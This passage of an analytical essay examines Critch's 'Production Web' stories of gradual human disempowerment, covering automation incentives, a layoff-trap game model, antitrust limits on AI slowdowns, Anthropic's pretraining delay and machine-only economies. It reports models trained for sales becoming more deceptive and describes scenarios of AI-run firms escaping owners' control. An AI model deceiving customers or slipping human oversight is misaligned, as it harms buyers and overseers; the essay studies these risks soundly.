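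Deception and success didn't always increase together either. Qwen made more misleading claims in its sales pitches, but its sales barely rose. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The trained models may have done better mainly because they wrote better, with some false claims as a side effect.

Simulated customers are also easier to fool than real ones. They can't examine the product, return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims. When El and Zou replaced the customers' personalities with demographic profiles, misleading sales claims and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The gain in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou add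 that simulated customers will be a realistic test if AI agents come to do most of the buying.

The experiment supports part of Critch's account, because the models sometimes became less honest although nobody asked them to. It doesn't measure how much a company gains by giving up honesty. To measure that, El and Zou would have needed to train another model to win sales while penalizing it for false claims, and compare the two. They suggest something similar for future research. If the honest model sold nearly as much, a company would gain little by giving up honesty, as Christiano would expect.

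### How much review companies keep

Companies already differ widely in how much AI output they check. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked 20% of it or less. A single survey can't show whether the companies that checked less were growing faster. This one also predates the widespread use of AI agents that act for a company, and checking a draft before publication is easier than checking thousands of purchases.

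Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions and let agents assist with them. Reviewing only these transactions would slow a company's growth far less than reviewing every decision. In the earlier example, a company that reinvested daily fell to half its relative size in six years because each round waited two days for review. If only one round in a hundred had to wait, the same decline would take about 190 years. Such a company could have people check every decision that might do irreversible harm and still lose little ground to competitors, provided that such decisions were rare and someone could recognize them in advance.

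## Whether rival firms could agree to slow down

A company loses little speed by having people check its most dangerous decisions, but its board may refuse to slow down at all if its rivals don't. Critch calls this a bargaining failure and wants all the boards to slow down together. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that researchers should study how companies could reach such a bargain, since companies already have commercial reasons to build AI that does what they want.

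Even if every company's board wants to slow down, the companies may not manage it. The first company to slow down loses business, and the harm continues as long as its rivals carry on. If the rivals promise to slow down too, it can't easily check that they are doing so, because outsiders don't see how much work a company has given to AI. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break antitrust law.

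### A model of excessive automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose firms replace so many workers with AI that the firms end up worse off, even though every firm can foresee this. The workers are also customers, so each layoff removes some of the spending that the firms depend on.

The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
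| N | Number of competing firms, all alike |
| w | Wage for one task |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task |
| s = w − c | What a firm saves by automating the task |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products |
| η | Share of lost wages that workers recover, for example from new jobs or severance |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Customer spending the industry loses for each automated task |
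| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates |
| k | How quickly further tasks become harder to automate |

A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s. The industry loses ℓ in sales, but the firms divide those sales equally, so the firm that did the automating loses only ℓ/N. It also pays a cost for fitting AI into its work, which rises as it moves on to harder tasks. Averaged over all its tasks, automating a share α changes its profit by

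α(s − ℓ/N) − ½kα².

Its rivals' automation reduces its profit too, but by an amount it can't influence. Automating slightly more adds s − ℓ/N − kα, so the firm continues until that reaches zero:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Now suppose that the firms choose a single rate together, to make their total profit as large as possible. When they all automate one more task, each loses ℓ/N because of its own decision and ℓ/N because of each rival's, which comes to ℓ. The best joint rate is therefore

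α = (s − ℓ)/k.

Both formulas apply when they give a value between 0 and 1. The firms then automate ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k more than would be best for all of them together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of the income they lose. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the group. A monopolist bears the whole loss in sales and chooses the joint optimum, so in this model excess automation increases with competition.

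The formula for the firm's best rate doesn't include its rivals' choices. The same rate is therefore best for the firm whatever they do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

### Why talking doesn't help

The conflict is easiest to see when k = 0, meaning that all tasks are equally hard to automate, so a firm automates everything or nothing. Suppose there are four firms, and each automated task saves 0.5 of a wage but reduces customer spending by 0.81 of a wage. The loss would be that large if, for example, workers spent 90% of their income on the industry's products and recovered 10% of their lost wages. Few real industries depend so heavily on their own workers' spending, so these numbers suit a whole economy better than a single industry such as carmaking.

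Each firm that automates costs all four firms about 0.20 per task. The table shows how one firm's profit changes, in wages per task, compared with when no firm automates.

| Rivals that automate | If this firm automates | If this firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 0 |
| One | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Two | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| Three | −0.31 | −0.61 |

In every row, the firm does 0.30 better by automating. All four firms therefore automate and each loses 0.31, although each would have stayed at zero if none had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all held back.

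The four boards could meet, accept every number in the table and promise to slow down. Each would still gain 0.30 by breaking its promise, whether or not it expected the others to keep theirs, so the firms need something that enforces the agreement. Drivers choosing a side of the road only need to talk, because once they have agreed to keep right, nobody gains by keeping left.

An enforceable agreement could help its members even if some firms stayed out. If a contract restrained three of the four firms while the fourth automated, the three would each lose 0.20 instead of 0.31. But the fourth would gain 0.30, so every firm would rather stay out and let the other three sign. A contract between only two firms would leave them worse off, with each losing 0.41. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove more generally that a group of M out of N firms takes account of only M/N of the lost spending, so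 some excess automation remains unless every firm joins.

They add that in a large industry, the damage one firm does to any other is too small to be worth negotiating over. Rivals also can't check how much a firm has automated, so a contract would be hard to write and even harder to enforce.

### Remedies in the model

A universal basic income would not slow automation in the model, because it adds the same amount to spending whatever a firm decides. People would be better off, but the firm would still gain 0.30 by automating. A tax on profits would not slow automation either, because it takes the same share of profit whether or not the firm automates, so automating remains more profitable.

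Retraining and severance pay help, because workers who recover more of their lost wages can spend more. Giving workers shares in their company also returns some of the profit to the industry as sales. These measures usually only reduce the excess, though it would disappear if workers recovered everything they lost. A firm wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because it would pay the full cost while most of the extra spending went to its competitors.

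The remedy that fully works is a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task. In the example that is 0.61 of a wage, exactly the loss that one firm's decision causes its three rivals. A firm that automates then saves 0.5, loses 0.20 in sales and pays 0.61 in tax, leaving it 0.31 worse off than if it had not automated, whatever the others do. Any tax above 0.30 would stop automation in this all-or-nothing case. The exact rate matters when some automation is worthwhile, because it reduces each firm's automation to the joint optimum and no further.

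The tax works, unlike a promise, because it changes what a firm earns from each task. A tax authority can also demand payroll and purchasing records that a competitor would never see. But if only one country introduced the tax, it could drive automation abroad, much as strict countries lose companies to lax ones in version 1c of Critch's stories. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest coordination between countries, or border charges like those in climate policy.

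Better AI makes the problem worse. If AI also lets a firm produce more, the firm expects to take customers from its rivals. Every firm expects this, but the gains cancel out once all of them have automated. The ideal tax would then be higher.

### What carries over to the Production Web

Firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model lose demand because they have laid off the customers they need. People still run those firms and could change course if they had a reason to. In Critch's stories, the harm is that people lose control. His companies eventually stop needing human customers, so falling sales to people would no longer hurt them.

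The model doesn't describe the early part of the Production Web either. The workers there leave with very generous retirement packages, and if these replaced all their lost wages, ℓ would be zero and the firms would automate exactly as much as was good for them. The model's division of the harm still applies, though. If ℓ stands for damage to a shared river, or to people's ability to shut the companies down, a firm keeps its whole saving and bears only part of the damage. Much of that damage would fall on people who own no company, so even an agreement among all the owners might allow too much of it. A monopolist could still drain the river, even though in the model a monopolist never automates too much.

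Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that layoffs haven't reached the scale needed to show the model's telltale sign, which would be profits falling while companies lay off large numbers of people. They assume one industry, identical firms and a single round in which all firms choose at once. The single round matters most for whether an agreement could hold, because it means no firm can respond to a rival's choice.

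### Agreements between firms that meet again

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the people who run the leading states and AI companies would probably face the same dilemma repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. The four firms show how. Suppose that they choose again every year, and that all of them hold back until one automates, after which they all automate for good. A firm that cheats gains 0.30 in the first year and loses 0.31 in every later one. If it values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

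0.30 ≤ 0.31 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.49. Companies usually value next year's profit at far more than half of this year's. If the rivals need two years to notice the cheating, δ has to be at least 0.70. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year would have to hide its automation for more than seven years to come out ahead.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas anticipate this argument and reply that automation is expensive to reverse, so retaliation can't undo what a cheating firm has done, and that firms which wait lose market share. But the threat of retaliation can still deter a firm that expects cheating to leave it worse off. Their point about market share is stronger. A company that expects one year's lead to decide the whole contest has little reason to fear what its rivals will do next year. Companies that build self-improving AI are more likely to expect this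 than steelmakers are.

Retaliation also requires rivals to notice cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on each leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks on similar terms. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down without revealing its secrets to competitors. Placing them with a foreign developer would be harder, because its government might treat them as spies.

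Davidson was optimistic partly because few people were involved, governments can regulate companies, and AI could help leaders negotiate. At worst, he thought, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had gained. That would require very obedient AI and would not help anyone outside the bunker.

### States with power over firms

Companies don't need to reach an agreement if a government can order all of them to slow down. Shulman argued this in 2021, and also claimed that honest AI advisers would warn governments in time. He put output at more than $20 trillion for the United States, more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The world figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and the others apparently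 don't, so on a consistent measure these countries produced more than half the total.

Shulman pointed out that the great powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He thought they were few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept a large loss and still stay ahead of everyone else. He expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war, which they have avoided because it would kill them too, than like climate change, where each country gains from leaving the effort to others. He made an exception for a world where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them.

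Critch asked whether American and Chinese cultures would race each other to give up control of their technology. Judging by the bets he said he would take, he put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at 3% or less. Both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years because AI researchers were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing for regulation.

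The estimates are personal judgments, but they show where the disagreement lies. Shulman replied that he found it hard to believe competition among corporate boards could end in extinction unless AI had badly failed the people it served, in governments as well as companies. He accepted that competition mattered because it was the main reason anyone would give inadequately obedient AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

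Shulman's argument is the stronger one for firms within one country. A government that can tax, license and inspect steelmakers can make them all wait for human review, and then no steelmaker loses customers to a domestic rival by waiting. His case is weaker between countries, because no authority can compel the great powers. It also depends on the danger being visible. In Critch's example of two cultures, each step is too small to make their leaders negotiate, so a warning would have to reach them while the losses still looked minor.

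### Antitrust law

A government can also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. Critch named antitrust law as one reason his boards never reach a bargain, and in 2026 the law became a practical problem for AI developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a deliberate pace.

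Amodei's September essay went further and called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

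US courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output, without examining its effects in detail. They judge other kinds of cooperation by the "rule of reason", asking whether the cooperation harms competition on balance. A good motive may not save an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

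According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration's phrase implies that the exemption would protect the companies from competitors. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

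Most antitrust experts who answered a November survey also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked them whether the law should treat an agreement to slow AI as ordinary safety cooperation. Several suggested that companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. The Justice Department answers such requests with a "business review letter", and the FTC with an advisory opinion. One expert thought the engineers' case might prevent regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

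By mid-November there was no settled answer on how far companies could go in coordinating. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks they have more room than the dispute suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Joint work on testing methods is much easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast companies develop new models.

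*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. The companies were able to agree on forms of review with the government involved, but the accord contained no commitment to slow down.

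Steelmakers that agreed to keep human reviewers would face the same legal difficulty. Their customers would probably pay more or wait longer, and the companies would avoid a form of competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* defines the joint optimum as the point where the firms' combined profit is highest, which is also what a cartel wants. A law requiring human review from every steelmaker would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement. One expert in the Chamber's survey similarly argued for regulating AI developers directly because their own incentives don't protect the public.

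### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has since slowed part of its work without waiting for an agreement. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and would not affect current products. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work.

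Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

A company might slow down alone if it expected something in return, and this is one explanation for why Anthropic would do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the four-firm example, a firm would hold back if doing so brought it staff or customers worth more than 0.30 of a wage per task.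 Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, and he agrees that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

Another explanation is that the 42-day delay in pretraining had little effect on Anthropic's overall progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The overall delay is much shorter than 42 days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

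Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Because the two analyses share a forecasting model, their agreement is little evidence that its assumptions are right.

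Amodei wants legislation that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days, but he thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. Both see one company's restraint as a start but think only governments can bring about a general slowdown, which is close to what the four-firm example implies.

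The delay concerns a company that builds AI, while most companies in the Production Web only use it. A few developers lead the field, they watch one another closely, and evaluators can work inside them. Thousands of manufacturers and suppliers would find it much harder to agree or check on one another. But if most of them bought their management software from a few developers, those developers could build in a pause for human approval before any irreversible decision, and all their customers would slow down at once. That would fail if customers could easily switch to a supplier that left out the pause, so the developers would need an agreement among themselves or a law that covered them all.

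## Whether an automated economy could go on without human customers and owners

A law or an agreement to slow down works only while people can enforce it. In Critch's stories, they lose that ability when the companies stop needing people. For the stories to end as they do, a group of companies must be able to supply itself with everything it uses, and their owners must be unable or unwilling to keep the companies serving humans.

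### A group that supplies itself

Critch included a diagram of the companies in his 2021 post, and Critch and Russell published one in 2023. The diagram shows a closed production loop, a set of industries that together make everything they need without human workers or customers. Materials companies would mine and refine metals, and freight companies would move them. Real estate companies would provide sites, construction companies would build on them, and utilities would supply power. Precision manufacturers would use all of these to make robots and equipment for the other companies. In the story, the companies need only a few 3D printers to get started.

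In 2024 Critch called this the minimal set of industries needed to remove people from the economy as both producers and consumers. He had introduced the 2021 version more cautiously, as a picture of most of the companies involved. He didn't estimate how much each industry would have to supply.

Precision manufacturing is the hardest part to believe, because it has to include computer chips as well as robots. The most advanced chip factories depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and each has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A group that couldn't make these machines or a substitute would eventually run out of working computers. Any group would also have to replace its equipment as fast as it wore out. If its machines last ten years on average, it must rebuild about a tenth of them every year. A group that can rebuild only 8% will shrink, even if it includes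 every industry in the diagram.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, discusses this kind of bottleneck in a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*. In the extreme case, machines can do 99 of the 100 steps needed to make a product, and the last step still limits how much anyone can make. Companies can often work around a bottleneck, for example by using less of a scarce input. But Korinek puts purely cognitive work at only 10% to 20% of the economy. AI that could manage, negotiate and write software, but not do physical work, would leave most of the loop dependent on people. He expects such AI would make physical automation far more valuable and draw a lot of investment into it.

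### Algae, colonies, oil companies and ants

Self-sufficient companies could still choose to serve people, just as a farmer who could live off his own crops still sells the surplus. Critch and Russell argue only that harm could follow as a side effect. They compare the loop to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes produces toxins that harm swimmers. The bloom is a good example of a self-sustaining system that does damage without any aim, but algae have never had owners or customers, so the comparison doesn't show how a company would lose them.

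The comparison with colonies supports the idea that an industry can depend on people at first and later become independent. However, colonists revolted because they wanted to govern themselves, and most of the companies in the stories don't want that. The United States also kept trading with Britain after independence, though it no longer had to.

Critch and Russell's comparison with the oil industry helps explain why an automated economy would be hard to shut down. People built the oil industry, but it is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. However, much of the industry's political strength comes from its human owners, workers and customers, so an automated group of firms that had dropped all of them would have fewer allies. Critch and Russell add that tobacco was similar for many years, but that governments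 eventually made progress. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. People might have much less time to regulate an AI industry, which Critch and Russell expect could act far faster than oil companies do.

The comparison to ants that can digest only what acacia trees provide illustrates why people might defend companies that harm them. The rest of the comparison doesn't fit Critch's ending, because an acacia benefits from feeding its ants, which drive off animals that eat its leaves, and so both survive. People in the Production Web would depend on companies that got nothing from them in return, so their position would be much weaker than the ants'.

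### What people lose with their wages

Companies now have a strong reason to serve people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and his colleagues, gives the example of someone in a rich country who can reliably buy a coffee. The economy seems to meet this person's needs because they have money to spend, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI replaces human labor, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to serve them.

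Economic models support the claim about wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that labor's share of national income approaches zero as computing power grows. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, rather than zero, but the economy outgrows them. If total wages stayed the same while the economy grew 100-fold, a labor share of 60% would fall to 0.6%.

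The change could also come late and suddenly. Korinek describes a simulation in which wages rise until machines do about 80% of all tasks, then plummet. Workers would be doing better than ever for most of the transition, which is when they would have the most power to demand protection. The 80% figure depends on the values he chose, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Governments, too, have probably treated people less badly because they needed their labor. In the debate on Davidson's notes, one participant said that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thought this was because those governments needed their citizens. But institutions also have other reasons to serve people. Companies sell to pensioners, who do no paid work, because pensioners have savings, pensions and votes. Whether the same could be true of everyone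 depends on who buys what the machines make and who owns the machines.

### Machines as customers

A company that makes goods for people can't survive without human customers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of excessive automation is built around that problem. But a mine that buys robots and a robot factory that buys metal are each other's customers. Economists count equipment purchases as investment, which is part of demand even if no consumer ever benefits. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that in an economy without people, demand would consist basically of investment by firms. That investment would serve no purpose, but it would continue because the fastest-growing firms would come to dominate. The paper leaves open whether the growth of each firm would make the whole economy grow.

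Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does work as people do but which someone can own and add to, like a machine. Investment in automation has to come out of savings, and at first some of those savings are workers'. Automation that replaces workers too quickly can therefore cut off part of its own funding. It breaks away from this dependence once

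savings from capital income + savings from AI income ≥ investment needed to maintain and extend automation.

For example, suppose an economy produces 100 and needs to invest 30. The owners of capital and AI earn 60 and save 40% of it, or 24, while workers earn 40 and save 15%, or 6, so the economy needs the workers' savings. If the owners' income rises to 75, they save 30 and can fund all the investment themselves. This could happen even if automation lowered total output slightly. If output fell to 98 and owners received 78 of it, they would save 31.2, which would be enough if the required investment had risen by no more than 1.2.

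Edhan and Hellman show how an economy could run without workers' savings, but they don't show how it could run without owners. All income in their model goes to somebody, and the owners in the example have more than half of their income left to spend. Workers don't necessarily lose out either, because more AI raises their earnings if it is a poor substitute for human work.

#### Korinek's model of people and machines

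Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, takes the further step of treating machines as buyers. Economists normally assume that people consume and machines are tools. In his model, both supply work and both absorb output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. A person absorbs food and housing, for instance, and a data center absorbs electricity and replacement chips. Everything the economy makes goes to one or the other:

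X_h + X_m = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T).

X_h and X_m are the amounts that humans and machines absorb, L_h and L_m are the work they supply, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. The equation can still balance when humans absorb nothing (X_h = 0), so Korinek concludes that a machine-only economy is possible. The machines don't have to be conscious or want anything, and he points out that computer viruses already absorb resources.

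In Korinek's model, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, while more productive ones can allow more people to live. His slides give no numbers, but a simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, people do no work, and m machines produce 60√m units of output a year. Each machine needs one unit a year for upkeep, and each person needs one to live.

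| Machines | Output | Upkeep of machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |

Someone who owned all the land and machines would stop at 900 machines, because any further machine would add less than it cost to maintain. Companies that shared the land without paying for it would keep adding machines. At 900, the average machine produces two units and takes one to maintain, so a company gains by adding another, although most of its gain comes out of other companies' output. The companies would continue until there were 3,600 machines and nothing was left for people.

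The people in Critch's stories die in much the same way, because the companies use up water and air that nobody charges them for. In the example, machine customers make this outcome possible, but it happens only if nobody can limit the companies' use of the land. Korinek also sees the danger in scarce resources like land. He suggests guaranteeing everyone enough income to live on, reserving some property rights for humans, and steering technology in a better direction. If people in the example kept the land and charged rent for it, the companies would have a reason to stop at 900.

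### Who owns the companies

Christiano asked why a company would lose so much control of its resources that it could no longer pay its shareholders. Critch agreed that competition pushes companies toward investing as efficiently as possible, but thought that, taken to the limit, this was incompatible with human existence. In that limit, companies reinvest all they earn and never pay anything out. Christiano answered that a company can spend a few percent of its income on people and fall only slightly behind its competitors. This answer is strong as long as the company's owners can insist on the payment.

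In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can remain customers and owners in an automated economy. Those who own capital will still receive income from it when wages disappear, and can have very capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to humans. If they do earn wages, these may fall to the cost of running the AI, because it is easy to make more copies, and the systems would then have nothing left to save. Even if they earned more, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

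Davidson also saw no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning anything. A person can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible for them, without any oversight, and still own the proceeds. In the example with 900 machines, the 900 units left after the machines' upkeep would go to the human owners. That is enough to keep 900 people alive, or to let ten live in luxury while the others starve. Even if Davidson is right, people without capital are protected only if somebody shares the income with them.

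He suggested that governments could do this by using taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new decision every year. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, favors a public fund that gives people a stake in the growing share of income that goes to capital. He thinks this would keep consumer demand strong without discouraging investment, as a tax on AI companies might. Alaska already has such a fund, which holds some of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

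#### When a legal title is not enough

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why they would depend on it any more than they do today. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. This is a good reason to worry about an economy where everyone lives like a pensioner, but it doesn't explain why the state would stop enforcing people's claims, particularly if those who run it own shares too.

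Owners can also keep their titles but lose practical control, as British monarchs did with the taxes that officials still collect in their name. A shareholder who wanted a dividend would need an automated company to declare it, an automated bank to pay it and perhaps an automated court to enforce it. The earlier paper on growth and degrowth cites estimates that automated systems already determined between half and two-thirds of US share trading in the years before 2015. But the profits from those trades still went to the people and institutions that owned the accounts, which fits Davidson's view. Delegation becomes dangerous when an owner can no longer take back control. Whether the owner can do so depends on whether the AI is obedient.

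Reinvestment could also reduce tax revenue. Another participant pointed out that an AI company has many ways to blur the line between consumption and investment. Governments usually tax profits after a company has deducted its costs, so a company that spent nearly everything on new data centers for itself might owe very little. Davidson called this a distinctive and interesting way for the economy to shift toward what AI systems prefer. A government could respond by taxing land, energy or computing power, which are harder to hide than profit.

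In version 1d of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a DAO, or software-run organization, seems to serve no human owner. It makes a fortune on the stock market and buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. No shareholder can demand that the DAO spend its profits on people. But courts and share registries would have to recognize the DAO as an owner, and a government could forbid that. Davidson responded to the idea of AI-only companies by saying that a human should ultimately own them unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

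Korinek's work allows for an automated economy with or without human owners. According to Darden School of Business' *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, he expects "AI-enhanced elites or autonomous machines" to dominate the labor market once AI surpasses general human intelligence. Elites who kept control would have good reason to keep themselves alive, and Davidson thought keeping everyone else alive would take very few of their resources. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted that they would choose to, because with enough technology a rich owner or a government might prefer to spend those resources on AI systems that imitate the best of humanity.

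### Industries that only people need

Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve only people, and he calls the goal regulatory capture by humanity. The term usually means that an industry has gained control over the agency that regulates it, but here people as a whole would be the special interest. Critch thinks the industries that serve only people must gain enough from AI over about five years to keep pace with the machine economy. His own company collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

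Critch conceded that the plan works only if people keep some economic or political power. Another reader thought that machines would scale up so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny in comparison. If human-serving industries and the rest of the economy started at equal size, and the first grew 5% a year while the second grew 20%, the second would be more than 50 times as large after 30 years. Hospitals, schools and other human-serving industries would have to defend their interests against that much larger sector.

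A small industry can still be well protected if the law gives it what it needs. Farming is the best example, because factories can't use land and water reserved for growing food. This is close to Korinek's idea of reserving property rights for humans. A health care company has no similar claim on resources, although it could lobby for clean air and water.

Version 1d also shows why it matters who runs these industries. The real estate DAO builds robotic farms and free solar-powered homes, completing 100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year. People are delighted, but the DAO controls the farms and houses and uses them to win public support. In Critch's story, industries that serve people are not enough to save them. People also need to own or control those industries, so his remedy depends on the same question of ownership that Davidson raised.

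### What still needed people in 2026

AI has started to run small businesses, but people do the physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money. Andon Labs employees had to restock the shelves. Andon Market, the AI-run store in San Francisco, also relies on human employees. Under Argentina's bill for AI-run companies, people would remain legally responsible even when software made the decisions.

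Payments are closer to what Critch described. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, which lets a program pay for data or computing time when requesting it. One agent can use it to pay another without a bank account. In September 2025, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a person has authorized an agent to buy. Both differ from the untraceable dealings in version 1a, because x402 payments generally appear on a public ledger and Google's mandates give auditors a record of who approved what. People or companies also have to provide the money the agents spend.

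*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents traded for themselves. The agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating, but they received no economic instructions. They produced things of value, exchanged resources and sometimes supported one another. This makes machine demand easier to imagine, but the researchers had created both the need for energy and the opportunities to earn it. Outside the simulation, an agent's owner pays for its electricity and can stop paying.

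Physical production is further from full automation, though parts of it have been automated for years. The mining company Rio Tinto uses driverless trucks to haul iron ore in Western Australia, and staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. People still have to build and repair the trucks. For production to run without people, machines would have to do that work and also build the mines, power lines and chip factories.
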